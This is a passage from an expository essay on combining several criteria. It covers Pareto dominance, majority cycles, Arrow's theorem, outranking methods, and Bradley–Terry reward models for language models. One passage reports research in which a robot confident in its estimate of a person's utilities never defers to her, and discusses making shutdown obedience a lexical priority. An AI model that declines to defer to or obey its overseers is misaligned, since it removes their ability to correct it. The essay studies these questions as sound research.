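To calculate it, we list the options from best to worst on the last criterion. Only the options before the k-th can dominate it, since they are the only ones that beat it on that criterion. It is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first k options on the other d − 1 criteria. Each of those k options is equally likely to be undominated, so the probability is U(k, d − 1)/k. Adding these probabilities for every position gives:

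U(n, d) = U(1, d − 1)/1 + U(2, d − 1)/2 + ... + U(n, d − 1)/n

With one criterion there is always one undominated option, so U(k, 1) = 1. For two criteria and 100 options, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2. We can then use the values for two criteria to find those for three, and so on.

| Number of criteria | Undominated out of 100 | Undominated out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
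| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 104 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 1,880 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 103,000 |
| 20 | 99.99 | 895,000 |

*Maxima in hypercubes* (2005) gives a simpler approximation for a fixed number of criteria d and a very large number of options n: (ln n)^(d − 1)/(d − 1)!, where (d − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d − 1. It works well for few criteria, but for ten criteria and a million options it gives about 50,500, roughly half the correct figure.

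With enough criteria, almost no option is dominated. One option dominates another, meaning it beats it on all d criteria, with probability 1/2^d. Since n options form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, the average number of pairs in which the first option dominates the second is n(n − 1)/2^d. This average falls to about 1 when d is about 2.885 ln n, which is about 40 criteria for a million options. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that there are many dominated options well below this number of criteria and almost certainly none well above it. Close to it, the number of dominated options follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. With a million options and exactly 40 criteria, there is about a 40% chance that no option is dominated.

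Real criteria are rarely independent. If cars that are cheap to run also tend to be cheap to buy, fewer cars are undominated than in the table. If safer cars always cost more, no car dominates another, even on those two criteria alone. Still, when there are many criteria and they do not largely overlap, a rule that permits any undominated option may exclude very few options.

### Letting a majority of criteria decide

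We could rank more pairs by putting one option above another whenever it is better on most criteria. Suppose three criteria rank four options as follows.

| Criterion | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | x, y, d, z |
| Second | y, d, z, x |
| Third | z, x, y, d |

To find the best option, we compare y with x, then the winner with z, then the new winner with d. x beats y on the first and third criteria, z beats x on the second and third, and d beats z on the first and second. The procedure selects d, even though y is better than d on every criterion.

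The example comes from Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008), in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*, who tell it with voters instead of criteria. Each step follows the majority, and in a transitive ranking the same three comparisons would have found the best option. The result also depends on the order of the comparisons, called the agenda. Any of the four options can win:

| Agenda | Winner |
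|---|---|
| z and d, then y, then x | x |
| x and z, then d, then y | y |
| x and y, then d, then z | z |
| x and y, then z, then d | d |

Voters can avoid some of these results by thinking ahead. In the original agenda, they would know that choosing z over x in the second round leads to d, so two of the three would vote for x instead and x would win. Osborne (2025) reports in *Sequential pairwise voting* that when voters reason like this and each vote eliminates an option, there is never another option that every voter prefers to the winner. One person who compares options by counting criteria doesn't have this protection, because criteria can't vote strategically.

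Without d, the three orders become x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The majority results form a cycle, as they can for the parent who follows the majority of her three children. Such cycles are not rare if the orders are unrelated. Bouyssou and colleagues cite a calculation that with 11 options and 25 orders drawn at random, every order being equally likely, about half the time no option beats all the others. This would be less likely if the criteria mostly agreed.

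In 1953 David McGarvey proved that with enough criteria, the majority results can follow any pattern. To make a beat b, we add two criteria. The first ranks a first, b second, and the other options after them. The second ranks the other options in reverse order, followed by a and then b. Both criteria rank a above b, but they order every other pair in opposite ways, so together they change only the majority result between a and b. Repeating this for every pair produces the pattern we want. The majority results therefore need not be transitive, even if every criterion ranks the options transitively.

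### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Perhaps another method of combining the orders would do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method meets a short list of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states for people's preferences. With criteria in place of people, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for every combination of orders.
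- *Ordering*: the overall result is always complete and transitive.
- *Unanimity*: an option that is better on every criterion is better overall.
- *Independence*: how two options compare overall depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- *No dictator*: no criterion decides every comparison on which it is not tied, whatever the other criteria say.

No method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two criteria, and the number of criteria is finite. Majority comparison meets every condition except ordering.

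The proof looks for groups of criteria that determine the overall ranking of any pair on which their members agree. Suppose a is above b overall whenever every criterion in a group ranks a above b and all the others rank b above a. Take a case in which the group's order is a, b, c and the other criteria rank b above both a and c. Then a is above b overall by assumption, and b is above c by unanimity, so a is above c by transitivity. The other criteria may rank a and c either way, so by independence a is above c overall whenever the whole group ranks a above c. Similar steps extend this result to every pair.

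All the criteria together form such a group, so there must be a smallest one. Suppose that it has more than one member. Pick one member, and consider these orders:

| Criteria | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| The chosen member | a, b, c |
| The rest of the smallest group | c, a, b |
| All other criteria | b, c, a |

The whole group ranks a above b, so a is above b overall. If c were above b overall, the overall ranking would follow the rest of the group against all other criteria, making the rest a smaller group of the same kind, which is impossible. So b is at least as good as c overall, and a is therefore above c. But only the chosen member ranks a above c, so the overall ranking follows that criterion against all the others. The smallest group must therefore have only one member, and that criterion is a dictator.

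In a lexical ordering of the criteria, the first criterion is a dictator because it decides every comparison except those in which it ties. The ordering meets Arrow's other four conditions, and any method that meets them must give one criterion this kind of priority.

People have applied the theorem to criteria for almost as long as it has existed. Morreau mentions work by Kenneth May in 1954 on how one person's preferences form, a book by Arrow and Hervé Raynaud in 1986 on industrial decisions, and Samir Okasha's 2011 argument about choosing between scientific theories. However, most people think that some criteria matter more than others, whereas voters should usually count equally. A person may also have already compared some pairs of options overall, which gives them information that an election doesn't start with. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that analysts often use those judgements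 to set the parameters of a method.

The most important difference concerns the strength of preferences. Arrow's framework uses only the order of the options on each criterion, because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. But someone comparing flats may know how much rent she would pay to shorten her commute by ten minutes, and can then rank the flats by a weighted sum of their features. Other flats don't affect how the sum ranks any two, and it never produces a cycle. It avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than orders. However, it needs a rate of exchange between the criteria, and people who find two options incomparable say they don't have one. I think the theorem is most relevant to them, because they have the strongest reason to count criteria instead of adding up amounts.

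We could also ask less of the overall ranking and require only strict betterness to be transitive, so that two options can count as level without being exactly equal. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that there must then be a group of criteria with two properties. If every criterion in the group ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too, and if any criterion in the group does, the overall ranking cannot reverse that order. If the group includes only some of the criteria, the rest cannot override it. If it includes all of them, one option is better overall than another only when no criterion ranks it lower, which again leaves most options undominated.

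### Choosing from a cycle

We can also accept cycles in the majority results and look for a reasonable way to choose despite them. If one option beats every other, it is the obvious choice. Otherwise, we can choose from the *top cycle*, the set of options that each beat every other option directly or through a chain of wins. In the four-option example, x beats y, y beats d, d beats z and z beats x, so the top cycle contains all four options, including d, which is worse than y on every criterion.

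The *uncovered set* avoids this mistake. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Here d beats only z, and y beats both d and z, so y covers d. Nothing covers x, y or z, so they form the uncovered set. An option that is worse than another on every criterion is always covered, because any criterion that ranks it above a third option also ranks the better option above that third option. However, the uncovered set can still be large, and in Condorcet's cycle it includes every option.

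A *Copeland count* gives each option one point for every option it beats. Here x and y tie with two points each, while z and d get one each. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use the same pattern of wins in *Tournament Solutions* to show that a second count can change the result. If we count again with only x and y, x wins.

In 1781, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed adding up each option's places in the separate orders and choosing the option with the lowest total. In the example, y comes second, first and third, for a total of 6. The totals for x, z and d are 7, 8 and 9, so y wins. This method, the *Borda count*, always produces a complete and transitive ranking, and it never puts an option above one that is better on every criterion. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate independence, and so must a Copeland count, which also always produces a ranking.

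### The ranking with the fewest reversals

John Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the criteria, counting one reversal each time a criterion puts a pair in the opposite order. The ranking x, y, d, z matches the first criterion exactly. It has three reversals with the second, which puts x below the other three options, and three with the third, which puts z above the other three. Its total is six, and every other ranking has at least seven. Patrick Slater's related rule counts only how many majority results a ranking reverses. It gives the same answer here, because x, y, d, z reverses only z's win over x.

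These rules save us from choosing a cycle's weakest link by hand, but they can take a lot of computing. The number of possible rankings grows from 24 for four options to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. Some methods are faster than trying every ranking, but all the known ones can still become extremely slow as the number of options grows. They slow down because cycles overlap. Reversing one result may break several cycles, while reversing another breaks only one, so we can't settle the cycles separately.

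Brandt and colleagues report that three groups independently proved in 2006 and 2007 that finding Slater's ranking is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of options. The problem is NP-hard even with 13 criteria. Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard, because McGarvey's construction turns any pattern of results into criteria in which every win has the same margin, and for such criteria the two rules choose the same rankings.

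NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the hardest cases. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that for any percentage we choose, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking whose number of reversed results is within that percentage of the minimum. For most purposes, then, the more serious objection to these rules is that irrelevant options can affect the result, as they can with Borda and Copeland counts.

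### How an extra option changes the order of two others

The four-option example shows how much influence a poor option can have. Without d, the other three options form Condorcet's cycle, and every rule treats them alike.

| Rule | Best of x, y, z and d | Best of x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | All four | All three |
| Uncovered set | x, y and z | All three |
| Copeland count | x and y | All three |
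| Borda count | y | All three |
| Kemeny's rule | x | All three |

Adding d makes y the only winner under a Borda count and x the only winner under Kemeny's rule, although nobody would choose d over y.

An added option can also reverse a strict ranking. Suppose that three criteria rank flat A above flat B, and two rank B above A. A's places add up to 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and B's to 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, so a Borda count, which favours the lower total, puts A first. Then a flat D comes on the market that is worse than B on every criterion, but better than A on the two criteria that favour B. A drops to third place on those two criteria, so its total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, and the Borda count now puts B first.

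| Criteria | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Three criteria | A, B, D |
| Two criteria | B, D, A |

A's total is now 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9, while B's is still 8. B moves ahead of A, although the order of the two is the same as before on every criterion and A still beats each of the other flats on a majority of criteria. Tsoukiàs, in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*, gives a similar example with seven examiners, in which the top two of four candidates swap places when another candidate drops out.

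The new result has some support, because D falls between B and A on two criteria. That may be a sign that B is much better than A on them, and there is no such sign on the other three. But this is weak evidence about the size of the differences. If the landlord had instead listed a flat slightly worse than A, the evidence would have favoured A. Bouyssou and colleagues think the problem is more serious when options are ranked on several criteria than in elections, because the list of options in a decision is seldom given in advance. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the ranking of the serious options by adding others that nobody will choose.

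### Outranking methods

In the late 1960s Bernard Roy and others in France began to develop methods that compare options by majority but do not insist on ranking every pair. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, says that they were responding to difficulties in applying numerical value functions to practical problems. The oldest and simplest method is ELECTRE I. It gives each criterion a weight and says that one option *outranks* another if two conditions hold:

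- The criteria on which it is at least as good have a large enough share of the total weight.
- On no criterion is it worse by more than a fixed limit, called the veto threshold.

Suppose a city compares two sites for a power station, with scores out of 100. Outranking requires 70% of the weight, and safety has a veto threshold of 30 points.

| Criterion | Weight | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
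| Cost | 40% | 80 | 60 |
| Speed of construction | 35% | 70 | 60 |
| Safety | 25% | 40 | 65 |

Site A is better on criteria with 75% of the weight, and it is only 25 points worse on safety, so it outranks site B. If B scored 75 on safety, the difference would be 35 points and the veto would stop A from outranking B. B would not outrank A either, because it is better on criteria with only 25% of the weight, so the two sites would be incomparable.

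The weights work like numbers of votes. Raising A's cost score from 80 to 100 makes no difference, because A already gets all the votes assigned to cost. In a weighted sum, a weight sets how much a point on one criterion is worth in points on another. The city can therefore use ELECTRE I without deciding how much money a point of safety is worth, but it must still decide what difference in safety would be too large for any saving to justify.

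If the city requires 100% of the weight, one site outranks another only when it is at least as good on every criterion. Lowering that requirement or raising the veto thresholds makes more pairs comparable, but it also makes cycles possible. With equal weights, no vetoes and a requirement of two thirds, outranking is the same as majority comparison in the four-option example, and x, y, d and z form a cycle. ELECTRE I merges the options in a cycle into one class before selecting, so it no longer distinguishes d from y.

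When no cycles are left, the method selects a set of options called the *kernel*. No member of the kernel outranks another, and every option outside it is outranked by at least one member. This narrows the choice but need not identify a single best option. Suppose that A outranks B and B outranks C, but A does not outrank C. The kernel is then A and C, even though B outranks C. If A is no longer available, the kernel is B alone.

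PROMETHEE, a family of methods from the 1980s, uses the size of differences more fully. For each criterion, it turns the difference between two options into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. It then combines these degrees across the criteria and compares how strongly each option is preferred to the others with how strongly the others are preferred to it. Bouyssou and colleagues describe it as generalizing the Borda count. If any advantage counts as a full preference and the criteria have equal weights, PROMETHEE gives the same ranking as the Borda count. It can therefore also move B above A when D comes on the market.

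Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, conclude from research on choosing with intransitive preferences that nobody has found a procedure that suits every case. Bouyssou also thinks it makes little sense to look for the "true" weights and thresholds of an outranking method, particularly when the decision-maker is a government or a company whose preferences are only partly formed. He treats the method as a convention that helps people organize their judgements, and recommends checking which conclusions still hold when the weights and thresholds change. In the power station example, A outranks B as long as the required share is at most 75% and the veto threshold is at least 25 points. A city that is unsure whether to require 70% or 80% has not yet found a reason to prefer either site.

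## Fitting numerical scores to pairwise judgements

The sorting methods in the previous section treat every answer as correct. A statistical model can allow for mistakes by giving each option a score and treating choices as partly random, so that the higher-scoring option in a pair is chosen more often, but not always. One mistake then has little effect on the ranking. Developers of language models use this method to turn people's judgements about pairs of responses into a single score for each response, and train the language model to increase that score.

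### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

In the Bradley–Terry model, if options i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that someone chooses i over j is:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and, independently, to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The paper uses the model to rank Indian states and counts each indicator as one contest between two states, much as a majority rule counts criteria.

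Louis Thurstone's model from the 1920s is very similar. Each time a person considers an option, its value to her is an average value μ plus a random error from a normal distribution, and she picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the chance that she picks option i over option j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Both models can be fitted without an answer for every pair. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits Thurstone's model to a language model's choices among 500 concepts, using 12,500 comparisons, although there are 124,750 possible pairs.

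To fit the Bradley–Terry model, we choose the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that each option's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, the scores therefore rank the options by total wins, as a Borda count does. Adding a poor option can then reverse the order of two good ones, as it did for the flats in the previous section.

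Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) requires that a chain of comparisons connect all the options. If some people compare only careers in law and others only careers in music, their answers can't show how the law scores relate to the music scores. For the best-fitting scores to be finite, a chain of wins must lead from each option to every other (*ResponseRank*, 2025). This stronger condition fails for someone who never makes a mistake, because widening the gaps between her scores always makes her answers more likely, so no finite scores fit best. The model can therefore estimate the size of a gap only because people's answers are inconsistent.

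### What a difference between scores measures

The difference between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A must beat C nine times as often as it loses, or 90% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle of options.

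Even when choices pass this test, a score difference measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which may have little to do with how much better that option is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Almost everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so both score differences are large and about the same, although the second improvement matters far more.

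Careless answers have the opposite effect. Someone who chooses correctly half the time and at random otherwise picks the better of two options 75% of the time, so the fitted difference in score is 1.1, however strongly she prefers the better one. Passing the test also doesn't show that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that choices made from a habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats can fit the model perfectly, even when the worse answer is ranked first.

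### Two patterns that one score cannot fit

Suppose A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. Each option wins as often as it loses, so with equal numbers of comparisons all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. More data does not help, because no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

The small improvement argument leads to a different failure. Suppose A⁺ beats A 95% of the time, but each of them splits evenly with B. If every pair has equal weight, A⁺ averages 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 wins in its two comparisons. By symmetry we can give B a score of 0, A⁺ a score of t and A a score of −t. The predicted wins for A⁺ must also add up to 1.45:

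1/(1 + exp(−2t)) + 1/(1 + exp(−t)) = 1.45

The solution is t ≈ 0.66.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A⁺ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted scores imply preferences for A⁺ over B and for B over A that people's choices don't show. The scores also understate the one preference people did show, for A⁺ over A. The strength of the false preferences depends on which pairs people happened to compare. With ten times as many comparisons involving B, the predictions fall to 57% for A⁺ over A and 54% for A⁺ over B, even though nobody's judgements have changed.

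### Reward models

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the response's score. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The reward model is a neural network, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two stages of training but still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

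Scoring new responses by their features can introduce further errors. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option below another even if every person ranks it higher. In their example, everyone prefers c′ to c, although c′ has slightly less of one feature and exceeds c in a second by a much smaller amount. The comparisons among the other options give the first feature a large weight, so c′ gets the lower score. Without the restriction to weighted sums, the fit follows the Borda count, which always ranks an option above another if everyone prefers it.

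The Bradley–Terry fit can also fail to produce the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some weighted sum produces it. Ge and colleagues construct a rule based on Copeland counts that avoids both failures. They assume that people can legitimately disagree, whereas the usual statistical justification for the Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between people as errors about a common truth.

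Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, had already argued about whether a single number is enough. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximizing one reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward cannot properly handle conflicting objectives. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the conditions under which one reward can express a goal. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a condition about time, so the dispute was largely about completeness, continuity and independence.

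### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

A language model answers many prompts, and a change in training may improve some answers and make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only choices between responses can always select the model that the developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first giving a better answer about medicine and the second a better answer about poetry. One developer cares more about medicine and another about poetry, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. Because their choices are identical, any such method must select the same model for both developers, however many comparisons of this kind they make, and one of them gets the model they don't prefer.

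Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which took about 6–10% longer than simple choices. In one experiment, people also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 91.67% of the time, and DPO 33.33%.

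In a larger experiment with full training, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each case by the amount people said they would pay raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style. The weighted results suggest that the amounts carry information about importance that the choices lack, although nobody actually had to pay.

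Measuring preferences in money does not make incomparable options comparable. Someone who can't rank law against music has no definite price for exchanging one for the other. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. *ResponseRank* uses rankings of comparisons by strength of preference, but it too represents each strength as a difference between two utilities.

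### Forcing a choice between incomparable options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forced choices can make a rational person look irrational. They imagine someone with two utility functions. When she has to choose between options that the functions rank differently, she combines the two functions with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

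In the example from the section on several utility functions, she chooses A = (3, 1) over B = (1, 3) if the weight on the first number is just over one half, and B over A if it is just under one half. But she always chooses A⁺ = (3.1, 1) over A. Her choices therefore come close to the pattern in the table above. To an observer who assumes she has a single utility function, she seems to make mistakes, especially when her two functions conflict.

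Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that learns what a person wants from her choices. The robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. If she is rational, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she seems to make mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring only gives her a chance to choose wrongly, so the robot never defers. In their 1,000 simulations with a person who makes random errors, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

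They conclude that people must be able to say that two options are incomparable. If a rational person can give that answer, no other action is better for the robot than deferring to her. But their proof does not show that forced choices are useless. A robot that remains uncertain after forced choices may still defer, and a statistical model could allow the weights to vary. Letting people report incomparability is simpler, because the robot doesn't have to infer a conflict from repeated answers to the same question.

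Benavoli and colleagues also want robots to have lexical utilities, so that obeying an instruction to shut down or keep running outranks every task. A lexical ordering avoids two problems with adding a bonus for obedience to the robot's utility. A finite bonus must exceed whatever the robot could gain by disobeying, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, just as an infinite disutility of death made the three medicines equally bad.

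If the total value of the tasks has a limit, however, a large enough finite bonus gives the same ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that gave "do not kill" lexical priority might refuse to drive a car, because driving carries some risk of killing someone. They consider a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, which is plausible once someone has given the instruction. But many ordinary actions might slightly change the chance that a later instruction reaches the robot, and a strict priority would then let those tiny changes outweigh any difference in the value of the tasks.

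### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model gives each option a list of numbers and computes the odds for each pair from both lists. In the simplest version, each option is a point on a circle, and the logarithm of the odds that one option beats another is proportional to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three equally spaced options then form a cycle, and with a suitable scale each beats the next two thirds of the time. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested such models on response data containing cycles and found that they could represent preferences that a single score cannot.

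On the circle, an option can beat only those within the next half-turn, so no fourth option can beat all three members of the cycle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is still a cycle whose members no single option can all beat. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this hybrid outperformed both of its components, by 1.23% with one small language model.

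The hybrid can also reproduce the choices among A⁺, A and B exactly. If the three options count equally, their scores are 0.98 for A⁺, 0 for B and −0.98 for A. The cyclic part adds 0.98 in favour of A⁺ over A, A over B, and B over A⁺. The two parts cancel in both comparisons with B, which gives the observed 50%. The scores therefore still rank B between A⁺ and A instead of leaving it unranked against them, and the model fits the choices only by adding a cycle that is absent from them.

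If choices contain cycles, there may be no best response to train towards. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. A solution is a way of choosing responses that no other way beats more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, the solution picks each option a third of the time. For A⁺, A and B, any mixture of A⁺ and B is a solution, but no solution includes A. The solutions therefore use exactly the options that Sen's rule permits, without needing a score that compares A⁺ with B.

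Huang and colleagues combine the hybrid model with a training method that begins with the score and gradually adds the cyclic part. Their best language model had a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, and a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. It did better than models from an earlier game-based method that used only the score or only the cyclic part. Because the training schedule changed as well as the preference model, these results do not show how much of the gain came from representing cycles.

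### Rewards with several numbers

Two papers from July 2026 replace the single reward with several. One of them, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), lets people answer that one option is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Its model takes the difference between the two options on each objective and adds these up. A large positive or negative total makes a clear preference more likely, while a wide spread among the differences makes "incomparable" more likely. If A scores 3 and 1 on two objectives and B scores 1 and 3, the differences are 2 and −2, so the total is 0 but the spread is wide.

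The extra answer makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss function. A standard fitting procedure may therefore stop at scores that small changes cannot improve, even though much better ones exist. With two objectives, the answers determine the separate rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, though the rewards in each set add up to the same total.

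Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LEMUR* by asking a different teacher about each set of priorities. In one of their four simulated control tasks, one teacher wants a running robot to go fast and another wants it to save energy. The system learns a separate reward from each teacher, then trains several ways of behaving, each with different weights on the rewards. This system came closer than the other methods to a version trained on the teachers' true rewards. Systems that pooled all the answers into one reward, or averaged the two learned rewards, made little progress.

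The comparison favours methods that produce several behaviours, because Adikari and colleagues score each teacher's result by the behaviour in the set that suits that teacher best, while a system with one behaviour has to satisfy both teachers with it. Against another method that also trained six behaviours, *LEMUR* covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs on one task, and the difference was within one standard deviation on the other three. The main experiments used programmed teachers, and Adikari and colleagues were themselves the teachers in the human trial. Each teacher has a single utility function, so the system represents disagreement between people, not one person's inability to rank two options. Someone still has to choose which behaviour to use.

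### The case for a single score

That last step is the best argument for a single score. A robot can't run both fast and slowly, and a language model has to give one response. Using several rewards postpones the trade-off but doesn't remove it. A related result, from the section on choosing with an incomplete ranking, is that a plan maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities if no available plan improves on it when plans are judged by their overall chances.

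A single score is also easy to use, because developers can rank any number of responses by scoring each one once, and training has a definite quantity to increase. Drago and colleagues' results also give the score some support, since in their model the sum is the only part of the reward that comparisons always determine. The 1.23% improvement from adding cycles is small enough that a developer might reasonably prefer the simpler method.

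These advantages apply to any single score, however the developer obtains it, so they do not justify inferring the trade-off from forced choices. In the example with A⁺, A and B, the predicted chance that A⁺ beats B fell from 66% to 54% after a change in how often people compared each pair. A developer could instead first ask which options people find incomparable, and then choose the weights openly. This also produces a single score, but other people can see where the weights came from and argue about them.

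### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers also fit these models to the choices of language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 language models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences. The correlation was −0.67 on questions from Quora. Some weaker models tended to pick whichever option came in a particular position, but excluding the models with the strongest position bias only weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On a second dataset, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

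A single score may not fit the judgements even when they contain few cycles. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared graded series of options with other statements. A clear trend in the expected direction appeared in 77.2% of the tests, but only 59.5% on average showed an improvement at every step. The paper treats the steps without improvement as incoherence. Some could instead reflect incomparability, because in the small improvement argument A and its slightly improved version A⁺ are each chosen over B half the time.

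Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items, with varied wording and in both orders. The items were jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities compared by population, and isotopes compared by half-life. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random errors could not explain the results. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices fail even the weaker test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which requires only that some fixed ranking agree with the more frequent choice for every pair.

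Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several transitive rankings, as people may have done in Tversky's experiment. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single one. For the accident cases, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 2.6 for the human data. For the jokes, it was about three for Gemma 4 31B, so a model can be consistent in one area and not in another.

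They suggest that these rankings reflect the different values of the people whose writing and judgements went into training. But when OLMo 3 7B compared cities by population, fitting its answers took nearly five rankings, even though only one ranking is correct. Inconsistent factual errors can therefore produce several rankings, so a better fit from a mixture does not by itself show that a model has several sets of values.
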